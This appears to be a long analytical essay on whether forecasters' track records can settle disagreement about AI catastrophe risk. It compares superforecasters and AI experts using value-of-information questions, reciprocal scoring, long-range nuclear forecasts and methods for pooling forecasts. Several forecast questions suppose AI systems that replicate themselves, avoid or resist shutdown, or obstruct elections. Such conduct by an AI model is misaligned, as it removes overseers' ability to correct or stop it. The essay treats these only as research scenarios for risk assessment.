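For each question, participants gave the probability of a yes and their estimate of the risk if the answer was yes. The researchers then calculated each person's estimate if the answer was no, because the two estimates, weighted by the probabilities of yes and no, must average to the person's current estimate. For example, someone might put the risk at 20%, see a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and raise their risk estimate to 28% if it did. Their estimate if it didn't must then be (0.20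 − 0.35 × 0.28)/0.65, or 15.7%.

A question's value of information is how much its answer would change a forecaster's estimate on average. A question about a shocking event therefore has little value of information if the forecaster thinks the event almost certainly won't happen. These are the medians for five of the questions. FRI took each median separately, so the figures in a row don't average exactly.

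| Event by 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned) | Chance of yes (sceptics) | Concerned group's risk if yes / no | Sceptics' risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a set level of coding ability | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| Government requires testing before AI models are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
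| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |

A short-run question can help choose between the camps only if they expect different answers and the answer bears on the risk of catastrophe. If it doesn't bear on the risk, the more accurate camp has only shown skill at something else. On the coding question, the sceptics expected much the same answer as the concerned group, and no answer would have changed their estimate of the risk. The testing question would show clearly which camp was more accurate, but the answer wouldn't change either group's median estimate of the risk.

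The question about replication and shutdown would narrow the disagreement more, and it was among the best the project found. For the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant, learning the answer would shrink the gap by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A yes would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, but they thought a yes very unlikely.

Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That is sensible, since peers would presumably have a reason, but it doesn't identify the reason.

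The low yield is partly due to arithmetic. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or above, because that possibility alone would push the current estimate past 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about one event at a time, and several surprises together might move people much further.

FRI tried a different way of finding such questions in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Interviewers asked 21 AI and existential-risk experts and three superforecasters which plausible events would significantly shift their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, including events that would matter only if an earlier one had happened. The researchers turned the responses into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters judged how much the answer to each would change their views.

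The researchers compared some of the questions from the interviews with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. Of the platform questions, 48% concerned the acceleration of AI and 7% concerned its harms, compared with 36% and 20% of the interview questions. A forecaster's record on popular platform questions about AI is therefore probably much better evidence of their skill at predicting how fast AI will advance than of their skill at predicting its harms.

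Even a ninefold increase in a question's value leaves that value small if it was very small to begin with. The top-rated question in the comparison, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffective response, was rated 6.3% as valuable as knowing whether AI would cause extinction. The best platform question was rated 0.28% as valuable. These ratings come from eight people's guesses about how they would react, and people may react quite differently if the event happens.

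### Extreme forecasts at long range

People may also forecast differently when nobody will check their forecasts. Karger and colleagues suggest this explanation for the XPT, where strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts only at long range. That pattern and the two sides' failure to converge are easier to explain if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views than if they weighed the evidence like ideal reasoners. They may have done this more freely on long-range questions because a poor score was less likely to embarrass them.

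If that is right, a good short-run record shows how someone forecasts when they expect to be scored, but may reveal little about how they forecast when they don't. That would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a forecaster's record from 2025 to judge their forecasts about 2100.

But honest disagreement about what advanced AI would do produces the same pattern. Someone who thinks the danger begins only when AI passes a certain level of ability had no reason in 2022 to predict anything unusual for 2024. Clara and David could agree on every question about the next two years and still differ thirtyfold in their forecasts for 2100, even if neither was worried about embarrassment.

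It also isn't obvious that the two sides disagree more about later dates, because the answer depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the XPT, the difference between the AI experts' and superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction caused by AI grew from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100, but the ratio fell from 200 to about 8. These are group medians rather than the forecasts of the strongest proponents, and ratios between such small probabilities may not mean much.

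The 2023 collaboration gives some reason to doubt that fear of a bad score explains everything. On a question about evidence of misaligned AI by 2030, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' 1%. Those are bold forecasts on both sides, and at least one group will look foolish within a few years. (Individuals had some protection, because FRI published their views under aliases.)

Both explanations could be partly true. One way to tell them apart is to ask forecasters what would happen soon after a particular advance in AI. If they disagree about catastrophe because they have different views of what advanced AI would do, they should disagree sharply even about its immediate effects.

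### Disagreement about the same AI

METR and FRI asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters questions of roughly this kind in a pilot, which METR published soon after GPT-5's release. One question was whether AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The measure was "effective compute", which treats better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

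The participants then supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, which closed most of the gap. The participants would have learned much less from scores above human level on RE-Bench, since many already expected those by 2027. The AI Digest respondents who forecast RE-Bench well were therefore right about a result that is weak evidence even on whether AI progress will accelerate.

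The participants also forecast four extreme events, among them world energy use doubling or halving in a single year. For all four, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar factors, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. For example, an expert at 18% and a superforecaster at 0.4% who both tripled their estimates would end up at 54% and 1.2%.

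Even here, the two groups pictured somewhat different AIs. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided on that. METR treats the results as suggestive because there were only 18 participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

A larger study reached a similar conclusion about the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, much as LEAP describes those scenarios. They then divided the variation in the 69 economists' forecasts into four parts. For average annual growth in the five years to 2030, the shares were:

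| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

Disagreement between economists accounts for 16.4% of the total variation in their growth forecasts, and about 98% of that disagreement is over how a given level of AI would affect growth. For labour-force participation in 2050, disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario accounts for 39.7% of all the variation, compared with 0.2% for disagreement about which scenario will occur. These economists disagreed mostly about the economic effects of AI, whereas Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about the AI itself.

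The 0.3% is so low partly because the economists surveyed gave similar probabilities to rapid progress. The middle half put the rapid scenario at between 6.7% and 20%, and typically expected growth to be about a percentage point higher in it, so moving from one end of that range to the other changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points. The middle half of their median growth forecasts within the rapid scenario ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points. A sample that included people nearly certain of rapid progress would show more disagreement about capabilities.

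Some of the disagreement within scenarios may also come from different assumptions about capabilities. Each scenario combines software skills with robotics, so two economists could both assume rapid progress but imagine AI with different abilities. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

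Predicting economic growth is very different from predicting catastrophe, and an economist's view of how fast firms adopt new technology has little to do with whether AI will try to kill anyone. Still, it would not be surprising if people who disagree about what very capable AI would do to national income also disagreed about whether humanity would survive it.

### Questions closer to the danger

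Forecasters could also build track records on short-run questions that aren't about benchmarks, such as how often AI causes serious incidents, whether developers lose control of their systems, and whether safety measures work. The answers would be at least early signs of what more advanced AI might do and how society would cope. The superforecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' study tended to find questions about concrete harms the most informative.

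The AI Digest survey's questions on OpenAI's risk ratings were somewhat relevant to catastrophic risk. According to Epoch AI, respondents underestimated the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats mainly because they didn't expect models to give people without expertise meaningful help in creating them, which GPT-5.2 seems to do. A forecaster who expected this understood something about misuse that correctly forecasting a mathematics score wouldn't show. But the rating covers only what a model could help a person do, and a catastrophe also requires someone to try and defences to fail.

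Incidents can be hard to interpret even after they happen. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about escalating "warning shots", meaning two events in which AI kills large numbers of people, the second worse than the first. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median risk was 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. In the detailed version, the figures were 17% and 23%. The wording may have differed, but either answer is also plausible, because deadly incidents are evidence that AI is dangerous and may also frighten governments into controlling it. Two people who both predicted the incidents could therefore disagree about whether they raised or lowered the remaining risk.

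People may also picture different events when they read the same question. When asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried participant might imagine one that defies governments, while a sceptic might imagine one that technically meets the criteria in a laboratory test. Precise thresholds help reduce this ambiguity. One of the best questions in McCaslin and colleagues' set specifies, among other things, AI systems in some country preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

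Well-written questions of this sort could test the two groups' forecasts against each other far better than benchmarks have. On replication and shutdown, the concerned group gave a probability of 25% and the sceptics 1%, so a yes would be 25 times as likely under the concerned group's forecast as under the sceptics'. A no would favour the sceptics by a factor of only 1.32, but ten noes on independent questions with the same forecasts would favour them by a factor of 16.

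Most of the collaboration's questions resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute has not settled how much to trust the more accurate group's forecasts for 2100 after that. The participants' answers suggest that the two groups would still disagree. If evaluators found that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown, the sceptics' median probability of catastrophe by 2100 would rise to 1%, and the concerned group's would be 25%.

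## Substitutes for a long-run track record

Nobody has a track record on questions about 2100 yet, but other evidence might substitute for one. If forecasting skill lasts for years and applies to questions about events decades away, a short record is better evidence of long-run accuracy than it seems. And if people who predict other forecasters' answers well also predict events well, researchers can use those predictions to score forecasters today on questions at any horizon.

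### Skill that lasts for years

The Good Judgment Project scored many of the same people for several years and found that one year's best forecasters were mostly still good the next. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the correlation between people's accuracy in one year and the next at about 0.65. If scores follow a bell curve, that correlation implies that people in the top 2% one year would have an average score at about the 94th percentile the next. If their results had been pure luck, their average would have fallen to the 50th.

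Some of this persistence may come from the project putting its superforecasters in elite teams. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested superforecasters years after the tournament, using an online survey instead of teams. In June 2021, 17 superforecasters and 1,284 members of the public predicted ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The superforecasters' median score was 0.87 standard deviations better than the average of people who had no reward for accuracy, compared with 0.53 for members of the public who could win a prize for accuracy.

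The superforecasters also typically worked for 135 minutes, compared with 41 for the people competing for the accuracy prize. Part of their lead may therefore come from effort, and they may not make the same effort on a question about 2100 that nobody will score in their lifetime.

Someone who forecasts well three weeks ahead in both 2012 and 2021 has shown that their short-range skill lasts, but hasn't shown that they can forecast nine years ahead.

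One way to check whether lasting skill goes with a particular view of AI is to look at forecasters who do well repeatedly. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results tried this with a yearly contest run by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander had singled out a few forecasters, mostly for strong results two years in a row, including the forecasting group Samotsvety, the platform Metaculus and, more tentatively, the forecaster Peter Wildeford. All three had higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. As the reader admitted, the sample is tiny, and forecasters who belong to the same social circles may share opinions for reasons unrelated to skill.

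### Why old forecasts are hard to score

The obvious way to measure long-range forecasting skill is to score forecasts made decades ago. Luke Muehlhauser found in a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, that many old forecasts are too imprecise to judge. One from 1975 predicted that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000, but it was unclear whether a single brief transmission would count. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if, for example, a government agency stops measuring the quantity.

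Old forecasts also tend to lack probabilities. One from 1980 gave only a single figure, 6.35 billion, for the world's population in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, but we can't fully judge the forecast without knowing how sure the forecaster was.

The XPT's questions are far more precise, but the one on AGI could still be hard to resolve. It depends on Nick Bostrom's judgment, and he was born in 1973, so someone else will presumably have to judge the outcome for 2100.

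### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock collected some long-range forecasts that included probabilities. The last of these became checkable in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the full set in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The experts had worked or written on the relevant subject, and the non-experts were highly educated generalists. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, participants also answered 40 questions about whether borders would move or regions would break away. They spent roughly a minute on each country in both years.

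These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column shows the score for answering 0% every time.

| Subject | Years ahead | Experts | Non-experts | Predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
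| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Proliferation experts were more accurate than non-experts at every horizon. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

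Expertise made no difference to the accuracy of forecasts about borders. Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely reason is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political scientists know much less about what makes borders change.

Both groups beat the no-change rule at 10 and 25 years, while individuals in the XPT failed to beat it even over two or three years. This is some evidence that long-range forecasting isn't hopeless. But the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they warn against sweeping conclusions.

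There is also less evidence of skill at 25 years than the table suggests. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. Because the forecasts were cumulative, Pakistan's 1998 test counted as a success for anyone who had predicted in 1997 that it would test within 25 years, even though the test came just one year later. Only North Korea's test came more than ten years after a forecast. It took place 18 years after the 1988 round, which had only four experts. The experts also gave lower probabilities to countries that never tested a weapon, but the no-change rule is right about those countries too.

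Tetlock and colleagues extrapolated the growth in errors and estimated that proliferation experts would still beat a person who always answers 50% after 100 years. That standard is easy to beat, since always answering 50% scores 0.25, while the no-change rule scored 0.12 at 25 years (lower is better).

The comparison of experts with non-experts doesn't show whether the individuals who did best over 5 years also did best over 25, which is what someone relying on a short record needs to know.

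### Nuclear war as a closer parallel

The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. That question is much more like the one about AI catastrophe, because it concerns a disaster with almost no precedent.

| By | Proliferation experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5% | 13% |
| 2022 | 11% | 18% |
| 2047 | 29% | 30% |
| 2097 | 40% | 42% |

Nobody had used one by 2022, so the experts have the better record so far. But their forecasts for 2047 and 2097 are almost the same as everyone else's, so nobody can use that record to choose between the groups.

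Accuracy did seem to favour one side of a disagreement about nuclear deterrence. People who thought deterrence was robust had better scores up to 2022 than people who thought it was fragile, who gave higher chances of war at every horizon. The correlation between this view and accuracy was about 0.5, but it rests on one event that didn't happen, which improved the scores of everyone who gave it a low probability. A correlation that strong between accuracy and views on AI risk would have looked like an important discovery in the XPT.

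Tetlock and colleagues also calculated what the scores would have been if nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The experts, who were actually more accurate than the others, would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73.

For disasters like this, the researchers recommend a logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the person gave to what actually happened. If a catastrophe occurs, forecasts of 0.1% and 10% get Brier scores of 0.998 and 0.81, which are both very bad. Their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 2.3, so the person who said 0.1% does much worse. This gives forecasters a stronger reason not to round small risks down to zero. But that person stays ahead as long as no catastrophe occurs, so the score doesn't show who is right in the meantime.

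### How far AI resembles these subjects

Like nuclear proliferation, the arrival of advanced AI depends on technical projects that few organisations can carry out, and outsiders can observe some of the inputs, such as reactors for nuclear weapons and spending on chips for AI. But Tetlock and colleagues picked subjects on which fewer than a quarter of the outcomes would change in 25 years, whereas AI benchmarks can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved in two or three years.

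Forecasting the effects of advanced AI is more like forecasting nuclear war, because there are no past cases to learn from. Most of the disagreement about AI risk is about these effects. So the study's encouraging results are mainly relevant to when AI will arrive, and much less to how dangerous it will be.

The people who showed long-range skill in this study were also specialists, not people selected for short-run accuracy. That would favour the XPT's AI experts over its superforecasters if AI resembles proliferation, but neither group if AI resembles borders. I don't think anyone could have been confident in 1997 about in which subject expertise would help, and it is no easier to tell with AI.

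### How reciprocal scoring works

Reciprocal scoring pays people for intersubjective accuracy, their skill at predicting other forecasters' answers, to encourage careful forecasts on questions that may never resolve. In its basic form, it works like this:

1. The organisers recruit people with strong track records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group.
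3. The organisers pay people more the closer they come to that median.

Rewarding forecasters for guessing what others will say can lead them to the truth. *Reciprocal Scoring*, by Karger and colleagues, illustrates this with three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changes their answer while the others keep theirs loses the prize. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the modelling, and that modelling leads everyone to the same figure, the others can win only by doing it too.

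The researchers also have a more general model, in which forecasters care partly about the truth and partly about matching the others. If these motives have weights α and π, a forecaster's best answer is (αT + πM)/(α + π), where T is their own estimate of the truth and M is what they expect the others to say. If they think the others are unbiased, M equals T, and their best answer is what they believe. If they think the others are ten points too low, and the weights are equal, their best answer is five points below T.

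Karger and colleagues argue that people with strong records have little reason to expect each other's forecasts to be biased in one direction. That is reasonable for next month's oil price, but the two camps' disagreement about AI risk is over whether the forecasters as a group are too low or too high.

Participants in the XPT gave their own long-run forecasts and separately predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. This dealt with part of this problem, because someone could put the chance of extinction at 20%, predict a superforecaster median of 0.4%, and get full credit if that prediction was correct.

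### Evidence that the incentive works

The June 2021 survey mainly tested reciprocal scoring. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned the members of the public to three groups. The first group could win prizes for accuracy, measured by Brier score, and the second for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third group's prizes were drawn at random.

The two groups with scoring incentives had almost identical median scores, 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations better than the control group's average. The control group's median was 0.34 better than its average, because a few very bad forecasts lowered the average. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (0.51 against 0.61, p = 0.03) but better than no incentive.

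People who try to match good forecasters' answers end up about as accurate as people who try to predict the outcome, at least on questions about the next few weeks. This is evidence about how incentives affect accuracy, but it doesn't show that the people who are best at predicting others' forecasts are also best at predicting events, which is what matters when choosing whom to trust. Hadshar notes some evidence of such a link at short range, but says it is unclear whether the link extends to long-range forecasts.

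A second study shows what can go wrong. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies, and were rewarded for predicting the other team's median. The teams had no contact, yet their estimates of how many lives each policy would save in 2020 had a rank correlation of 0.83.

Their forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were too low. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but the actual number had reached nearly 317,000 by late September. Two careful groups can evidently agree with each other and still err in the same direction, although vaccines and new variants made that year hard to predict and the participants' ranges were wide.

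In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, though on average the difference was only about 15%.

### Better predictors of others were less worried

In the XPT, forecasters with higher intersubjective accuracy, meaning they better predicted others' answers, tended to give lower estimates of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found this for catastrophe and extinction from every source it asked about, and Hadshar reports that it held among superforecasters and experts separately. These are the median estimates of AI risk by 2100 for everyone in each group and for the fifth who best predicted others' answers.

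| Outcome | Group | Everyone | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

The AI experts who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave an extinction estimate below the median superforecaster's, but there were only five of them, too few to make the result remarkable. The best fifth of superforecasters, a group of 16, gave estimates of catastrophe risk that barely differed from those of the other superforecasters.

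Superforecasters had better intersubjective accuracy than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may simply know each other's views, since they are a fairly small group and have discussed forecasts together for years.

The Forecasting Research Institute also scored the participants' short-run forecasts against real outcomes, but it found almost no relationship between this accuracy and their estimates of risk. That is consistent with the result for intersubjective accuracy. Suppose intersubjective accuracy has a correlation of 0.4 with short-run accuracy and −0.3 with estimates of AI risk. If nothing else connects short-run accuracy to those estimates, the correlation between them would be only −0.12. A study of 163 people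 would fail to detect a correlation that small about two times in three.

Even so, the near-zero result weakens the case for using intersubjective accuracy as a substitute. People would have more reason to trust the measure if forecasters who scored well on it tended to hold the same long-run views as those who were accurate on real events.

### Does it punish a correct minority?

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for knowing the majority view, even when the majority is wrong. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues propose using such measures to supplement ordinary accuracy scores, not replace them. But no accuracy scores exist yet for questions about 2100.

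Someone with an unusual opinion can still score well if they know it is unusual, but people tend to assume that others think somewhat as they do. In their paper on the XPT, Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

The way organisers measure closeness can make this worse for people with high estimates. Suppose the true median is 1%. Emma's own estimate is 20%, twenty times higher, and Farid's is 0.05%, twenty times lower. If each predicts a median halfway, in ratio terms, between their own estimate and the true median, Emma predicts about 4.5% and Farid about 0.22%. Each is wrong by a factor of about 4.5, but Emma is off by 3.5 percentage points and Farid by less than 0.8, so her squared error is about 20 times his. Under squared-error scoring, people with high estimates would look worse at predicting others even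 if they understood others just as well.

A minority can also be right because it has information that others lack. *Reciprocal Scoring* replies that large teams are likely to find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that none of them will is only 0.5%. But the team's median won't reflect what one person finds unless more than half the team is persuaded, and in the XPT four months of argument persuaded hardly anyone.

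A better defence of the measure is that predicting what others will say takes attention and some grasp of how they reason, which probably help with forecasting in general. The XPT's participants could learn how others reasoned from their debates, and according to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), they also saw other groups' forecasts and discussions before making their final updates. Someone who still greatly overestimated how worried the others were had missed information available to them.

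Overestimating how much others agree is also a little surprising if the proponents of AI risk are right because they noticed what most others missed, since they should then expect most others to disagree. They would have looked more like a well-informed minority if they had given high estimates and correctly predicted low ones from everybody else. The mistake doesn't mean they are wrong about AI, but it suggests that some of them misjudged how persuasive their arguments were.

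Researchers could separate understanding from agreement with the majority by comparing people who hold the same view. For example, some participants who put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10% will have known that the typical superforecaster put it below 1%, and others won't have. If those who knew were also more accurate on the 38 resolved questions, intersubjective accuracy would be measuring something useful beyond how common their opinions are. FRI could run the same comparison among people with very low estimates, some of whom presumably underestimated how worried the experts were.

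## How much weight a track record should get

Some people need a probability for a budget or an economic model before a better measure of long-run skill is available. They can trust the superforecasters, trust the experts, average the two groups' forecasts, or set the track records aside and judge the arguments themselves.

### The case for the superforecasters

Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, had to choose between the superforecasters and the experts in his paper on the returns to science. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also let terrorists design deadly viruses sooner. To compare these effects, he needed an estimate of the annual chance of extinction from such viruses. He derived an estimate of 0.00016% from the superforecasters' XPT forecasts and one of 0.02286%, 143 times as high, from the experts' forecasts.

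His conclusion depends heavily on which group's figure he uses. Faster science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than a certain number of years of humanity's present welfare, and that threshold is about 100 to 500 years with the experts' figure but 20,000 to 100,000 with the superforecasters'.

Clancy says he lacks the expertise to evaluate the participants' arguments himself. He puts the chance that the superforecasters are right, rather than the experts, at about 3 in 4, and gives three reasons. One is that people with high intersubjective accuracy, meaning they predicted others' answers well, gave lower estimates of risk, and he thinks they plausibly understood the opposing arguments best. The pattern was especially strong among experts. Those in the top fifth on this measure put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1%, compared with 32% for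 those in the bottom fifth.

He also suspects the experts of being pessimistic in general. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Such disasters have little to do with AI, so Clancy infers that one group has a general bias. He thinks the experts are more likely to be the biased group, because pessimists have a motive to study catastrophes, while superforecasters who are too optimistic find out when their forecasts fail.

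Finally, Clancy cites the little that is known about experts' records. Rhys (2023) asked academics and superforecasters to predict the effects of economic development programmes after two to nine years. The two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving ranges that contained the result. Gary Ackerman's 2014 report gives experts' estimates of how likely various groups were to attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. Clancy added these up and got 1.23 attacks from the experts' lowest figures, 2.75 from their midpoints and 5.4 from their highest figures, compared with apparently one actual attack.

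That is weaker evidence against the experts than it looks. If attacks are rare and independent, someone who correctly expects 2.75 of them will see one or none about 24% of the time. A single attack is only twice as likely under the lowest figures as under the midpoints.

The 2025 accuracy results are the most direct evidence on this argument from experts' records, because they cover the tournament's own participants. The Forecasting Research Institute found experts and superforecasters almost equally accurate, so the best available record no longer favours the superforecasters. The results also weaken the argument from intersubjective accuracy, since participants who forecast real events well did not tend to give lower estimates of risk.

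The 2025 study didn't test for general pessimism, so it doesn't refute that argument. But the argument has a weakness, because catastrophes are rare and someone who always puts their probability near zero will usually score well over a few years. That is a reason for people who are too optimistic about catastrophes to do well in forecasting tournaments, though Clancy sees none. Checking the participants' estimates for asteroids and supervolcanoes against the geological record would be a better way to find out which group is biased.

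Clancy's 3 in 4 is also a judgement about biological risk. He left out the dangers of AI, partly because companies rather than universities drive AI progress. One of his three arguments rests on experts' records, but it includes nothing about AI, the subject on which the experts' published forecasts have been clearly better.

### The case for the AI experts

In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, describes the case for trusting the experts but doesn't endorse it. The superforecasters showed their accuracy in what he calls "regular times". If AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier understand it, the superforecasters' records may deserve little weight, and it makes sense to defer to the experts.

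Under Bayes' rule, a person comparing two views multiplies the odds of one over the other by the ratio of the probabilities the views assigned to what happened. For the four AI outcomes, the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' multiply to about 65 if the outcomes were independent. If all four reflected a single surprise about the pace of AI, the factor is only between 2 and 4.

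The four surprises together probably provide an amount of evidence much closer to that of one independent surprise than of four. If their pairwise correlation were 0.7, they would provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent surprises, and the combined factor would be about 3.8.

For each factor, the table shows the resulting probability that the experts have the better view of the pace of AI. It does so for someone who began with no preference and for someone who began with Clancy's 3-to-1 odds in favour of the superforecasters, which he gave for a different subject.

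| Starting odds | Factor of 65 | Factor of 4 | Factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 98% | 80% | 67% |
| 3 to 1 for superforecasters | 96% | 57% | 40% |

Almost anyone who treated the outcomes as independent would consider the question settled. But if the outcomes count as one surprise, a person who initially agreed with the superforecasters ends up roughly undecided.

This is only an illustration, because the probabilities are group figures and perhaps no single participant gave all four. A proper update would use the probability each person gave to all four outcomes happening together, but FRI didn't ask for that.

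The calculation also compares the experts only with the superforecasters, so the update can favour the experts' view of the pace of AI even though that view was badly wrong. If the outcomes were independent, someone who had given each one a 60% chance would beat the experts by a factor of 65, the same factor by which the experts beat the superforecasters.

The main objection is that the AI experts may have been right only because specialists expect a lot from their own technology. Climate experts did too, and their forecasts were less accurate.

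### What the update does to estimates of catastrophe

Even if we accept the factor of 4, it applies to how fast AI advances, while most of the disagreement about extinction concerns what happens after advanced AI arrives. A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes.

Superforecasters' median forecasts were 74.8% for AGI by 2100 and 0.38% for AI extinction, and AI experts' were 87% and 3%. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its AGI figure gives the chance of extinction if AGI arrives, which is about 0.5% for superforecasters and 3.4% for experts. Giving the groups equal weight at each step produces an 80.9% chance of AGI and about a 2% chance of extinction if it arrives, so the overall chance of extinction is 1.6%.

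Updating by a factor of 4 on pace alone gives the experts 80% of the weight on arrival and raises the chance of arrival to 84.6%. The two groups still have equal weight on the danger, so the overall figure rises only from 1.60% to 1.67%. A factor of 65 would raise it to 1.72%. If the factor of 4 also applied to the danger, the overall figure would rise to 2.4%.

How much a track record should change estimates of extinction risk therefore depends on whether people who are right about benchmarks are more likely to be right about the danger, much more than on whether the four outcomes were one surprise or four separate ones.

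Skill at judging the pace of AI progress probably carries over to judging its danger to some extent. A person who understood in 2022 why language models were improving so quickly may also have understood something about how later systems will behave. The calculation also ignores ways an earlier arrival could raise the danger. But four benchmark results can't show how much of the factor should carry over, and anyone who applies all of it assumes that the experts judge danger exactly as well as they judge pace.

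The figures for AGI are also uncertain because only five AI experts answered that question. If the groups differed more on when AGI will arrive, pace would have more influence.

### Averaging the two groups

People who can't decide between the groups can combine their forecasts. The best argument for doing so is that the tournament's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

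That gain came from combining many individuals' forecasts. Averaging two groups' forecasts helps much less when both are too low, as they were about AI. On the four AI outcomes, the experts had a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. The average of their probabilities scored 0.69, barely better than the 0.70 expected from picking one of the two groups at random.

People also have to decide how to average. The simple average of 0.38% and 3% is 1.69%. (This is slightly higher than the 1.60% above, which came from averaging arrival and danger separately.)

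The other common method is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the two odds, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability. Here the odds are 0.00381 and 0.0309, the square root of their product is 0.0109, and the pooled probability is 1.07%. To give one group three times the weight, we raise its odds to the power of 0.75 and the other group's to the power of 0.25, then multiply them without taking a square root.

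| Weight | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters count three times as much | 1.04% | 0.64% |
| Equal | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| AI experts count three times as much | 2.35% | 1.80% |

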